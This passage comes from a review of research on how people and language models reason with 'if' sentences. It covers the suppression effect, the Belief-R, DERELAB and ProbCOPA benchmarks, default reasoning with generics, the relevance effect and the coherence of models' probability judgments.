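
If this account is right, people should keep the conclusion when they have no reason to worry about the further condition. Stevenson and Over tested this in 1995, in an experiment that Bonnefon and Hilton describe. Participants read that John will have a fish supper if he goes fishing, and that he will have one if he catches a fish. When they also read that John is always lucky when he goes fishing, they did not withdraw the conclusion that he will have a fish supper.

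Bonnefon and Hilton then investigated what caused the doubt. They gave 60 French-speaking students short conversations in which one speaker stated a conditional and another added a further condition. The students rated from 1 to 7 how likely the conclusion was, and afterwards judged whether the second speaker had meant to suggest that the condition might not hold.

The average rating was 5.57 when nobody added a condition and 4.02 when the speaker used the form "If the library stayed open, she studied late". The drop came almost entirely from the 47 students who thought the speaker was hinting at a problem. They averaged 3.62, and the other 13 averaged 5.46.

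In another version the speaker reversed the sentence, as in "If she studied late, the library stayed open". This makes it just as clear that she needs the library to be open, but only 45% of students took it as a hint, compared with 78% for the original order. The average rating was 4.92. So people seem to respond to why someone mentions the library as well as to what the sentence means. However, the students answered the question about hints after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying a low rating.

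"If car X10 runs into a brick wall, it will speed up" is a harder case for the probabilistic account. Almost nobody would believe this, yet when Rips asked people in 2001 whether the conclusion necessarily followed, they accepted modus ponens as readily as when the premise was that the car would stop. People can apparently set aside their doubts about a premise when instructed to, so it is puzzling that they don't do so in the library example.

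Cariani and Rips offer a solution that keeps classical logic. On their view, "If A, then B" means that B is true in every *relevant* situation where A is true. When people read "If it was raining, Alicia got wet", they don't consider situations in which she has an umbrella. A further sentence about her umbrella makes those situations relevant, and the first conditional didn't rule them out. The argument is valid for any fixed set of relevant situations, but the further sentence enlarges the set.

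This predicts that merely raising the possibility should be enough to make people withdraw the conclusion. When Cariani and Rips added "Alicia might have remembered her umbrella", acceptance of modus ponens fell from 92% to 56%. That experiment had only 16 participants, but the difference was statistically significant. In another experiment, people accepted the weaker conclusion that Alicia either remembered her umbrella or got wet about 90% of the time, so they had not simply rejected the first conditional.

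In each of these accounts, people come to think that having an essay to write may not be enough for the conclusion to follow. The probabilistic account describes how much that doubt should affect other conclusions, and the conversational account explains why a remark about opening hours creates the doubt. To give the usual human answer, a language model would also have to take into account a possible obstacle that nobody has said exists.

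### Belief-R

In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) turned Byrne's task into Belief-R, a large test for models. They used GPT-4 models to write everyday conditionals based on a database of common-sense causes and effects. In one problem, John feels smug if he buys a better fishing rod than Jessica's, and he feels smug if he wins a chess trophy. A model first answered a question about two premises, then a question with a third premise added.

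Of the 1,744 problems with three premises, half were based on modus ponens and half on modus tollens. The correct answer was to withdraw the original conclusion in 1,074 and to keep it in the other 670. Five people judged each modus ponens problem, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the total. They applied the same verdicts to the matching modus tollens problems without asking people to judge those.

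Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. Those with more than 6 billion parameters answered at least 75% of the two-premise questions correctly, so they could usually draw the original conclusion. The table shows how eight of the largest models did on the three-premise questions without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correct when it should withdraw | Correct when it should keep | Average |
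|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17% | 87% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 92% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% | 89% | 49% |
| Command R | 12% | 80% | 46% |
| Command R+ | 14% | 76% | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 55% | 35% |

The best models averaged 52%, barely better than a program that gave the same answer every time. A program that ignored the third premise and always kept the conclusion would score 0% and 100%, for an average of 50%. A program that always answered "may or may not" would also average 50%.

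Byrne's participants would have done much better by this measure, averaging about 80%. They withdrew the valid conclusions 62% and 67% of the time after the library sentence, and kept them 96% of the time after the textbook sentence. Her problems were different, and people would probably do better still on Belief-R's, since it excludes problems that people disagreed about. The models fell short mainly because they withdrew conclusions too rarely.

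Wilie and colleagues also report a trade-off in which models that were good at revising their conclusions were poor at keeping them when no revision was needed. Mixtral is the clearest example in the table. It withdrew the most conclusions when it should have, but kept the fewest when it should have kept them. The trade-off is hard to see among the other seven models. Claude 3 Sonnet was the best of them at withdrawing conclusions and still kept 83% of those it should have kept, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly on both.

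One would expect this kind of trade-off if a model became more cautious in general without getting better at telling an obstacle from an alternative cause. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since Mixtral's scores rose to 44% and 53% when the prompt told it to make a plan before solving the problem. For most of the other models, planning or reasoning step by step made little difference to the average.

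These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models do.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Byrne's first conditional leaves open whether it has exceptions, whereas default reasoning uses general rules that clearly have them. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A conclusion that new information can overturn is called defeasible.

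*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. The rules were generics, generalizations such as "birds fly" that remain true despite exceptions. For each pattern, the models answered yes or no to 20 ordinary problems and 20 matching problems about invented kinds, such as "zarpies". The answer key came from experts on default reasoning, not from an experiment on people.

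Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time on 15 patterns that experts consider uncontroversial, and GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 91%, though in Belief-R it withdrew only 20% of the conclusions it should have withdrawn.

The results probably differ because generics problems include the exception in their premises. In one pattern, the premises are that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does *not* fly. The 28 models got this pattern right 87% of the time on average. The premises in Belief-R don't include the library being closed, so the model has to work out that it might be.

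Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read some of the incorrect answers and found models treating "birds fly" as "*all* birds fly", or requiring a deductive proof when the question asked only for a reasonable inference.

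They also checked whether models can tell these questions apart. Take the premises "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It is reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but it doesn't follow deductively, because Chuck might be an exception. It would follow if *all* cats were cute. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers to problems of this form.

| Premise | Question | Right answer | Models answering "yes" |
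|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute | Is it a reasonable inference? | Yes | 81% |
| Cats are cute | Does it follow deductively? | No | 75% |
| All cats are cute | Does it follow deductively? | Yes | 75% |

On average, neither the word "all" nor the kind of question made much difference. Models that did better on the first question tended to do worse on the second. Some of the high scores for default reasoning may therefore reflect a tendency to accept any inference that looks like modus ponens.

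Exceptions become harder to handle when they interact. *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) tested GPT-4o on small sets of rules about an imaginary species. The model made no mistakes when each rule led to the next, but it gave the wrong answer in six of eight trials where conclusions blocked one another. One such set had these rules: X is typically an Arkon, Y is typically an Arkon, and if X is an Arkon then Y typically is not. The correct answer is that X is an Arkon and nothing follows about Y, because the rules about Y conflict.

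### Updating one fact at a time

*DERELAB*, the 2026 test in which most models showed confirmation bias, examines this kind of reasoning on a larger scale. Its 900 conversations contain 18,390 questions and use invented names for objects and creatures. Each conversation begins with general rules and then adds new facts one by one. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the question of whether a hypothesis is true. A program works out the correct answers.

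Some conversations use chains of default rules, such as "objects that are heavy are generally cubic". Others use inheritance, where subcategories have the properties of their parent category unless something blocks them. To measure confirmation bias, the researchers looked at cases where a model had just answered "yes", and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table shows the difference in percentage points for some of the models.

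| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time after it was given a fact that defeated the hypothesis. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B, whereas step-by-step prompts hurt performance in the generics experiment. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points with default rules.

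In the conversations about default rules, the models also said whether each fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly classified defeating facts as weakening 95% of the time, but its answer about the hypothesis itself was correct only 20% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. *DERELAB* interprets this as models recognizing the evidence but failing to act on it.

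However, the models were much worse at spotting weakening facts when the researchers asked about the effect of the fact before asking about the hypothesis. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%.

The answer key may also explain part of the gap. *DERELAB* describes the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", but "unknown" would sometimes be a better answer. Suppose heavy objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally green. If we learn that a certain heavy object is not cubic, we lose our reason for thinking that it is green, but to conclude that it isn't green would be denying the antecedent. If the key requires "no" in such cases, it counts a change to "unknown" as a failure to revise.

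Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5-mini stuck with its initial answer only 2% of the time in conversations about default rules where the correct answer changed. A breakdown of the wrong answers into "yes" and "unknown" would show how often each model kept its original conclusion. *DERELAB* also did not test people, so it does not show whether they would do better.

### Is withdrawing the conclusion the right answer?

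One could object that Belief-R penalizes models for following classical logic. Models are asked what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true, and in classical logic the original conclusion follows in all 1,744 problems, whatever the third premise is. A model that always kept the conclusion would therefore be right on every problem by that standard, but would score 50% on Belief-R.

The objection is correct about Belief-R's answer key. Where the key requires a model to withdraw a conclusion, it does so because at least four of five people chose that answer. Wilie and colleagues therefore measured how rarely the models agree with that majority, though they describe the result as an inability to revise beliefs. Coherence does not require withdrawal either, because someone who is sure that the library will be open can coherently remain confident that she will study late.

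However, there is a good case for the majority's answer. Readers naturally add "if she has an essay" to "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", which taken literally means that she will be there on any evening it is open, even without an essay. It is just as natural to add "if the library is open" to the first conditional, and the conclusion then doesn't follow from the premises. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning*, connect the suppression effect with Mary Henle's earlier argument that apparent errors come from premises people add from their own knowledge. On that view, Byrne's participants were reasoning validly from a fuller set of premises.

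The objection also applies to only some of the models' mistakes. When the third premise gives an alternative cause, the original conclusion still follows in classical logic, and most people keep it. Mixtral kept it in only 37% of these problems and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 55%, which is poor by either standard. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B come fairly close to answering as a consistent logician would.

The objection does not apply to default rules. Someone who says that birds fly is not claiming that every bird does, so it does not validly follow that a particular bird flies. A model that still concludes that a penguin flies is therefore wrong by any of these standards. There can still be disagreement about what to conclude instead, as with "no" and "unknown" in *DERELAB*.

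In Byrne's task, a researcher could ask a model whether the woman *must* study late if the premises are true, and then ask separately how likely she is to do so. If the model answered "yes" to the first question but gave a lower probability once the library was mentioned, it would have taken account of the obstacle and set it aside when asked about logic. If it answered "yes" and the probability didn't change, it would probably have missed the obstacle. Belief-R's single question can't distinguish between these cases.

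## Do models judge how probable an "if" sentence is as people do?

When the antecedent of a conditional supports its consequent, people rate the conditional's probability close to P(B|A), as the Equation predicts. When the antecedent is irrelevant, they rate it much lower. Three of the four language models tested on the same sentences also rated conditionals with irrelevant antecedents lower, though less systematically than people did. Other tests show that models avoid mid-range probabilities and that some models' estimates are inconsistent with one another.

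### The relevance effect

Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016), in *The relevance effect and conditionals*, asked people to rate sentences such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The sentence sounds wrong because Mark's socks have nothing to do with his television. Yet by the Equation it should be highly probable, because most televisions work and so P(B|A) is high.

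The researchers measured relevance by how much A changes the probability of B:

relevance = P(B|A) − P(B|not-A).

If 95% of televisions work whatever their owners wear, the relevance of the socks is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Relevance is positive when A makes B more likely and negative when A makes it less likely.

They wrote 12 short scenarios with 12 conditionals each, 144 in all. In one scenario, Sophia wants a Christmas present for her 13-year-old son Tim, who loves live role-playing. Giving him part of an orc costume makes it more likely that he will be excited (positive relevance), giving him a Barbie doll makes it less likely (negative relevance), and whether Sophia regularly wears shoes makes no difference (irrelevance). The antecedents and consequents also varied in how likely they were to begin with, so some irrelevant antecedents were paired with likely consequents and others with unlikely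 ones.

After exclusions, 348 people took part, and each rated one conditional from every scenario. They first supposed that A was true and rated the probability of B. On the next page, 94 rated the probability of "if A, then B", and 89 rated how acceptable it was, meaning how reasonable it would be to say in the scenario. The rest rated "even if" sentences. The table gives the estimated rating of the conditional, from 0 to 100, for people who gave B a probability of 0%, 50% or 100% when they supposed A.

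| Antecedent | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the consequent | 19 | 58 | 97 |
| Counts against the consequent | 3 | 33 | 63 |
| Irrelevant | 4 | 25 | 46 |

The Equation predicts ratings of 0, 50 and 100 in every row. The first row is fairly close, but in the last row people who were certain of B when supposing A rated the conditional at only 46 on average. People differed widely around that average. When the antecedent was irrelevant, some still followed P(B|A) almost exactly, and others seemed to ignore it.

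The participants who rated "Even if A, then still B" sentences followed P(B|A) about equally closely for all three relations. The Equation therefore describes "even if" better than it describes "if", the word it was meant for. This result also makes it unlikely that strange pairs of statements simply confused people.

Earlier experiments had missed the effect because of the sentences they used. In Over and colleagues' study of conditionals about causes, relevance ranged only from 0.23 to 0.32, so every antecedent supported its consequent. Other researchers had included irrelevant antecedents, but their conditionals were about packs of cards, where people have no everyday knowledge of what is connected with what.

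Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues explain the results with their Default and Penalty Hypothesis, under which people assume by default that A is a reason for B and go straight to judging P(B|A). If they notice that A is not a reason for B, they penalize the conditional and rely less on P(B|A). The hypothesis accounts for the success of the Equation in earlier work but does not explain how the penalty comes about.

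### Is relevance part of what "if" means?

According to inferentialism, a conditional is a condensed argument, and "if A, then B" means that A is a reason for B. Inferentialists therefore think the sentence about the socks is defective because of what "if" means. Defenders of the Equation usually reply that listeners expect relevance because cooperative speakers don't bring up socks for no reason, and not because relevance is part of the meaning of "if".

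Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues object that expectations about conversation should affect whether a sentence is acceptable, not how probable it is. In their experiment, relevance affected ratings of acceptability and probability equally. One could reply that people also consider whether a sentence is sensible to say when they rate its probability. But defenders of the Equation used the same kind of rating as evidence about the meaning of "if" when they argued against the material conditional, so they can't easily dismiss it now. This is an argument about consistency, not direct evidence for inferentialism.

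*Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test* (Skovgaard Olsen, 2017), a dissertation that includes the 2016 experiment, also reports later experiments in which relevance strongly affected how probable and acceptable people found conditionals, but not whether they called them true. The truth judgments count against the version of inferentialism on which a conditional is false if there is no connection between its two parts. The results are also puzzling, because the probability of a sentence is normally the probability that it is true.

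One possible solution is that "if" works like "but". In "He is a lawyer but he is honest", the word "but" suggests a contrast between the two facts, yet the sentence is true as long as he is a lawyer and honest. Similarly, "if" may suggest a connection between the two parts of a sentence, which would make relevance part of the word's conventional meaning but not a condition for truth.

A third explanation is that readers try to connect any two statements that come together, with or without "if", and find them incoherent when they can't. "Bats have wings. Paris is in France." is about as odd as "If bats have wings, Paris is in France". (Coherence here means coherence between sentences, not the coherence of probabilities.) *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect* (2023) tested this idea with 50 French speakers. They read eight pairs of statements in three forms: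 joined by "if", joined by "and", or as two separate sentences. For each one, they chose whether adding "as a result", adding "despite this", or adding neither best expressed how they understood it.

If the word "if" itself requires a connection, it should push readers toward "as a result" more than the other two forms do. In the first analysis, the form did seem to make some difference, which the researchers attributed to "and" because it doesn't allow the second statement to explain the first. For example, "someone dropped it" explains "the vase broke" when the two are separate sentences, but not when "and" joins them. Otherwise, they found that a connection between the statements affected all three forms in the same way.

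They noticed the exception only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. The participants also chose between readings rather than rating probabilities, so their choices don't directly explain why irrelevant conditionals get low ratings. The "even if" results fit the idea well, though, because "even if" and "still" signal that B holds despite A, which gives the reader the connection that the socks sentence lacks.

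Inferentialists have replied with experiments meant to show that a shared topic is not enough to make a conditional acceptable. *Probabilistic theories of reasoning need pragmatics too*, which reports work on conditionals about a randomly chosen card, argues that the new paradigm has paid too little attention to how people use language. Lassiter's 2025 talk abstract, *Explaining relevance and irrelevance in conditionals*, still described the effect as unexplained by most theories of what conditionals mean.

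The same rating from a language model can therefore be right or wrong depending on the theory. If a model gave the socks sentence a probability of 95%, inferentialists would say it was missing part of the meaning of "if", while defenders of the Equation would say the probability was correct but the sentence was odd.

### How four models rated the same sentences

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, gave the 144 conditionals to four instruction-tuned models released in 2024. These were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how probable B is supposing A, how probable the whole conditional is, and how acceptable the conditional is. The researchers asked every question five times and found the answers fairly stable.

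The table shows the average rating of the conditionals, with probability and acceptability ratings combined, when the prompt included no worked examples. The human averages come from the 2016 experiment.

| | Supports | Counts against | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 24 | 25 |
| Llama 8B | 51 | 23 | 13 |
| Llama 70B | 54 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 26 | 28 |
| Qwen 72B | 66 | 29 | 23 |

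All four models rated conditionals higher when the antecedent supported the consequent, but only Qwen 72B rated these conditionals nearly as high as people did. The models' ratings also clustered on particular numbers, whereas people's ratings were spread more evenly along the scale.

These averages do not isolate the effect of relevance. An antecedent that counts against B also tends to lower P(B|A), so a model that simply followed the Equation would also rate these conditionals low. Orth and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of each factor separately while allowing for differences between scenarios and between repeated runs. This let them compare a model's ratings of supporting and irrelevant conditionals when the model gives both the same P(B|A).

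The next table gives the estimated advantage of a supporting antecedent, in points out of 100, when P(B|A) is low and when it is high. A negative number means the model rated the supporting conditional lower.

| | Over irrelevant, low | Over irrelevant, high | Over opposing, low | Over opposing, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 52 | 15 | 34 |
| Llama 8B | 13 | 41 | 4 | 22 |
| Llama 70B | −1 | 5 | −8 | −5 |
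| Qwen 7B | 13 | 35 | 12 | 21 |
| Qwen 72B | 13 | 47 | 10 | 7 |

Three of the models rated conditionals with irrelevant antecedents lower, much as people did, and the drop was larger when P(B|A) was high. Qwen 72B came closest to people on irrelevant antecedents, but it distinguished little between antecedents that support the consequent and those that count against it. People's ratings for these two types differ by 34 points when P(B|A) is high.

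Llama 70B's ratings seem not to have depended on relevance. They rose by 0.65 points for each point of P(B|A), the steepest slope of the four models, and the type of relation had no significant effect. Orth and colleagues conclude that Llama 70B was less sensitive to relevance than the other models.

One reason to doubt this conclusion is that Llama 70B gave the irrelevant conditionals almost exclusively low ratings. Half of them have a consequent that is likely anyway, so a model that ignored relevance should have rated many of them highly. Llama 70B had probably already given the consequents low ratings when it was asked to suppose the antecedents. For example, it may have treated "Suppose Mark is wearing socks" as a question about whether socks would make the television work. If so, relevance did affect the model's ratings, but through its estimate of P(B|A), where relevance should make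 no difference. Comparing its average P(B|A) for the three relations would show whether this happened.

#### Size and prompting

Orth and colleagues report that larger models were not necessarily closer to people. In the Llama family, the 8B model showed a clear relevance effect, as people do, but the 70B model showed almost none. In the Qwen family, the 72B model was closer to people on irrelevant antecedents, and the 7B model was closer on opposing ones. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about size.

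Adding three worked examples to the prompt changed the results in unexpected ways. Llama 70B began to distinguish irrelevant conditionals from supporting ones, by 25 points when P(B|A) was high, but it also began to rate opposing conditionals 19 points above supporting ones. Orth and colleagues suspect their choice of examples was partly responsible. All three were about a woman named Luisa shopping for groceries, and they did not cover every combination of relation and probability.

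When given worked examples or prompted to reason step by step, every model rated a conditional's probability 5 to 12 points higher than its acceptability, whereas people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The examples contained slightly different numbers for the two judgments, which may have contributed to the models' gap.

The comparison was also slightly unequal because the human participants had rated P(B|A) for the same scenario just one page earlier, so they could easily keep their two answers consistent. The models judged the supposition and the conditional in separate prompts. However, some conditionals had only three human ratings, which makes the human figures for individual sentences uncertain.

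### Asking for a number or reading off token probabilities

Orth and colleagues got these ratings by asking the models for a number. Another method uses a model's token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence gives the probability that the model would produce that sentence.

The researchers also estimated P(B|A) by giving a model the scenario and the antecedent, then calculating the probability that it would continue with the words of the consequent. For the conditional, they gave it the scenario and calculated the probability of the entire sentence "If A, then B". These probabilities correlated only weakly with the ratings the models gave when asked. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

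Length is part of the reason. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a sentence of 8 tokens has a probability of about 0.004 and one of 12 tokens has a probability of about 0.0002, even if both describe equally likely events. Orth and colleagues corrected for this with perplexity, which is based on the average probability per token and is higher for less expected text. It would be 2 for both of these sentences. The correlations with perplexity were somewhat stronger, from −0.08 to −0.32, but still modest. (They are negative because a more probable sentence has a lower perplexity.)

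A deeper problem is that the probability a model assigns to a sentence measures how likely that wording is, not how likely it is to be true. Nicole, who has sensitive skin, may be very likely to get sunburned at the beach, but a model could express this as "she will get sunburned", "she'll burn" or "her skin will turn red", so each wording gets only part of the probability. Some obvious truths may also get a low probability because they are rarely worth writing down.

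Conditionals have an additional difficulty. The probability of the full sentence is

P("If A") × P("then B", following "If A").

The first factor is the probability that the model would write about A, so an unusual antecedent lowers the result, however strongly A supports B. Only the second factor resembles P(B|A), and even that depends on the wording.

Asking the model for a number avoids these problems and also works with models whose token probabilities are not public. Orth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the numbers stated by instruction-tuned models are often better calibrated than their token probabilities, meaning that they more closely match how often the model is right. However, the stated numbers vary between attempts, cluster around certain values, and don't show how the model arrived at them.

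There is a further reason to ask reasoning models directly for probabilities. A model that writes out intermediate steps may reach a different answer from the one it would have given immediately, so token probabilities measured before those steps may be misleading. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for asking directly in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, but they acknowledge that researchers still question how faithfully the stated numbers represent a model's uncertainty.

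### Everyday inferences in ProbCOPA

The models Orth and colleagues tested are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Kamath and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a new set of problems called ProbCOPA. Each problem describes a situation and a possible effect, and asks how likely the effect is given the situation, without using the word "if". The answer is a judgment of P(B|A), not of a conditional.

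The researchers started with 105 items from an older test, in which test-takers chose the more plausible of two effects. In one item, a drought has occurred in a region, and the two possible effects are that the crops perished or that the water became contaminated. Splitting each item in two produced 210 inferences, all plausible to some degree.

Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, with a guide that defined 50 as a "totally even chance" and 85 to 94 as "highly likely". The models received the same guide and rated each inference 30 times. When new participants rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, so the human results are highly reproducible.

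People's ratings were most often very low, very high or near the middle of the scale, but many fell between these points. The models rarely gave middling values. GPT-5 gave them more often than the other models did, but it also rarely chose the very middle of the scale. As a result, the models agreed well with people about effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but much less well about the rest.

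Part of the difference may arise because middling typical ratings reflected disagreement among people, rather than a shared judgment that the likelihood was medium. Whenever an inference had a typical rating of about 50, individual ratings were spread widely around that value. Still, a second group of people, unlike the models, reproduced the typical ratings across the whole scale.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. On each of the 210 inferences, Gemini 3's 30 answers were less spread out than people's ratings, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's. Raising the temperature did not fix this, because models often began to produce endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Telling a model to answer as a different person each time helped only slightly. Combining the answers of all eight models brought the overall pattern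 closer to people's, but the ratings of a second group of people were closer still.

The lack of variation is a serious problem if researchers want to use a model in place of a group of participants. It is not in itself a sign that the model judges probability badly, because all 30 answers come from one model, and nobody would expect one person's answers to vary as much as a group's. The shortage of middling values is harder to excuse, since it also affects the model's typical answer.

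More reasoning did not bring models closer to people. On the 30 inferences used for follow-up tests, raising the reasoning effort from low to high never significantly changed a model's typical rating. Gemini 3 tended to write longer reasoning for inferences that people disagreed about more (correlation 0.50). But the length of a model's reasoning correlated only weakly with how long people took to answer (at most 0.25 for any model).

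Kamath and colleagues read 100 of these chains of reasoning and found that 90 explicitly considered other things that might have happened. In one example, the inference was that someone with a flat bike tire then pumped air into it. Kimi K2 wrote that this was the most common response, but that the person might also replace the tire, take the bike to a shop or do nothing. These alternatives resemble the disabling conditions that make people doubt a modus ponens conclusion. It is surprising that models mention so many alternatives and then so often give an extreme rating, although the written steps may not show how a model reached its rating.

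### Agreement with people and coherence

Orth et al. and Kamath et al. both compared models with people. A separate question is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose three models judge the sentence about the socks, and each gives two ratings.

| | Television works, supposing socks | "If socks, then television works" |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 95 | 45 |
| Second model | 95 | 95 |
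| Third model | 20 | 20 |

The first model's answers are close to people's average answers, but they violate the Equation. The second model's answers satisfy the Equation but differ from most people's. The third model's answers also satisfy the Equation, but its estimate of P(B|A) is absurd, since Mark's socks don't stop his television from working.

The first model is incoherent if the probability of a conditional is simply P(B|A), because its two ratings then contradict each other. But if the conditional also means that socks are a reason for the television to work, the ratings are about different claims and can both be correct. By this measure, none of Orth and colleagues' models clearly satisfied the Equation. Even Llama 70B, which treated the three relations most alike, changed its rating by only about two-thirds of a point for each point of P(B|A), rather than the full point the Equation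 requires.

Researchers can test whether probability judgments are coherent without settling what "if" means, because every account of "if" accepts certain laws of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models of that time this way and found that their judgments often broke the laws of probability in the same systematic ways as people's.

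The most recent test is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who examined seven models in October 2026. Suppose a news source is either careful or careless. If the probability that it is careful is 0.7, and a claim it reports is true with a probability of 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it is careless, then the probability that the claim is true must be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate prompt, so the models could not see their earlier answers. The models had to judge whether the source was careful from evidence such as its record of past reports. Potash then compared each model's direct answer with the probability calculated from its other answers.

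The table gives the results in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when probabilities are near 50%. To test whether a gap was more than random variation, Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings. The "persistent gap" is what remains after removing the effect of the wording. It is a different kind of average from the one in the first column, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

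| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's answers changed with the wording, so averaging several attempts would remove much of its gap, while Gemini's inconsistencies remained no matter how Potash phrased the question.

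All seven models were nearly perfect on artificial problems that stated every number. They had more trouble judging claims made up of several connected facts, especially when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to rate these claims as more probable than its own estimates of the parts allowed. People are also known to overrate combinations of facts, but Gemini tended to underrate them, so current models do not all share this mistake.

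Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. Claude Opus 5.5's direct answers differed from the true values by 0.38 on average, about three times as much as they differed from the answers calculated from its own estimates. Some of this error was unavoidable, because no one can recover an exact probability from a word like "usually". But in every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers tended to go with larger errors, so inconsistency was a useful warning sign.

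None of Potash's questions asked for the probability of an "if" sentence, so a model could answer them all correctly and still rate the conditional about the socks at 45, 95 or anything else.

### Tests with cards and truth tables

There seems to be no published experiment in which language models do the card task from the human studies, or judge whether a conditional with a false antecedent is true, false or neither.

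The closest study is *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one problem, Mary had said that if Paul mowed the lawn he would get 50 euros, but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether Paul got the money. Morosi and colleagues found that some models followed the truth table perfectly but missed what people would take Mary to mean. However, the question is about whether the consequent is true, so the answers don't show whether a model would call Mary's conditional true, false or neither, or how probable it would judge the conditional to be.

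A card test would be easy to run. Suppose a pack has 10 yellow cards, 8 of them with circles, and 30 red cards, 24 of them with circles, and the rest have diamonds. The model is asked how probable it is that if a card drawn at random is yellow, it has a circle. The answer is 8/10 = 0.80 if this is the conditional probability, 8/40 = 0.20 if "if" means "and", and 38/40 = 0.95 if "if" is the material conditional. Models handle stated numbers well, so a wrong answer would be more likely to reflect how they interpreted "if" than a mistake in arithmetic.

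This pack would also test relevance, because 80% of the red cards have circles too, so being yellow makes no difference. In earlier experiments, people gave irrelevant conditionals lower ratings when they were everyday sentences, but not when they were about cards. A model would match this pattern if it answered 0.80 here and gave the socks sentence a low rating. If it also answered below 0.80 here, relevance would be affecting its judgments more broadly than it affects people's.

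People's answers also depend on how many problems they have already done. *Probability Logic (2019)* describes experiments in which people answered a series of such questions. Many who did not use conditional probability at first switched to it, and by the last questions about 80% of answers fitted it. A model that receives each question in a new conversation cannot make this switch. To compare it fairly with people who have had practice, researchers would have to ask the whole series in one conversation, without telling the model which answers were right.

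## Do models apply logical rules where people would not?

Many do, at least among models from 2024 and 2025. Some conclude that a woman in Stockholm is not in Sweden, because the argument has the form of modus tollens. Others miss what a listener would understand from "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven". But some answers that researchers counted as mistakes are reasonable replies to the questions the models were asked.

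### When the facts block a rule

Suppose someone says, "If Anne is in Sweden, she is not in Stockholm", and we then learn that Anne is in Stockholm. By modus tollens, it follows that she is not in Sweden. People who know where Stockholm is will give up the conditional instead, as in the earlier example of Arthur and the train to Edinburgh. The speaker may also have known where Stockholm is, but thought that Anne would probably be elsewhere in Sweden because she dislikes big cities.

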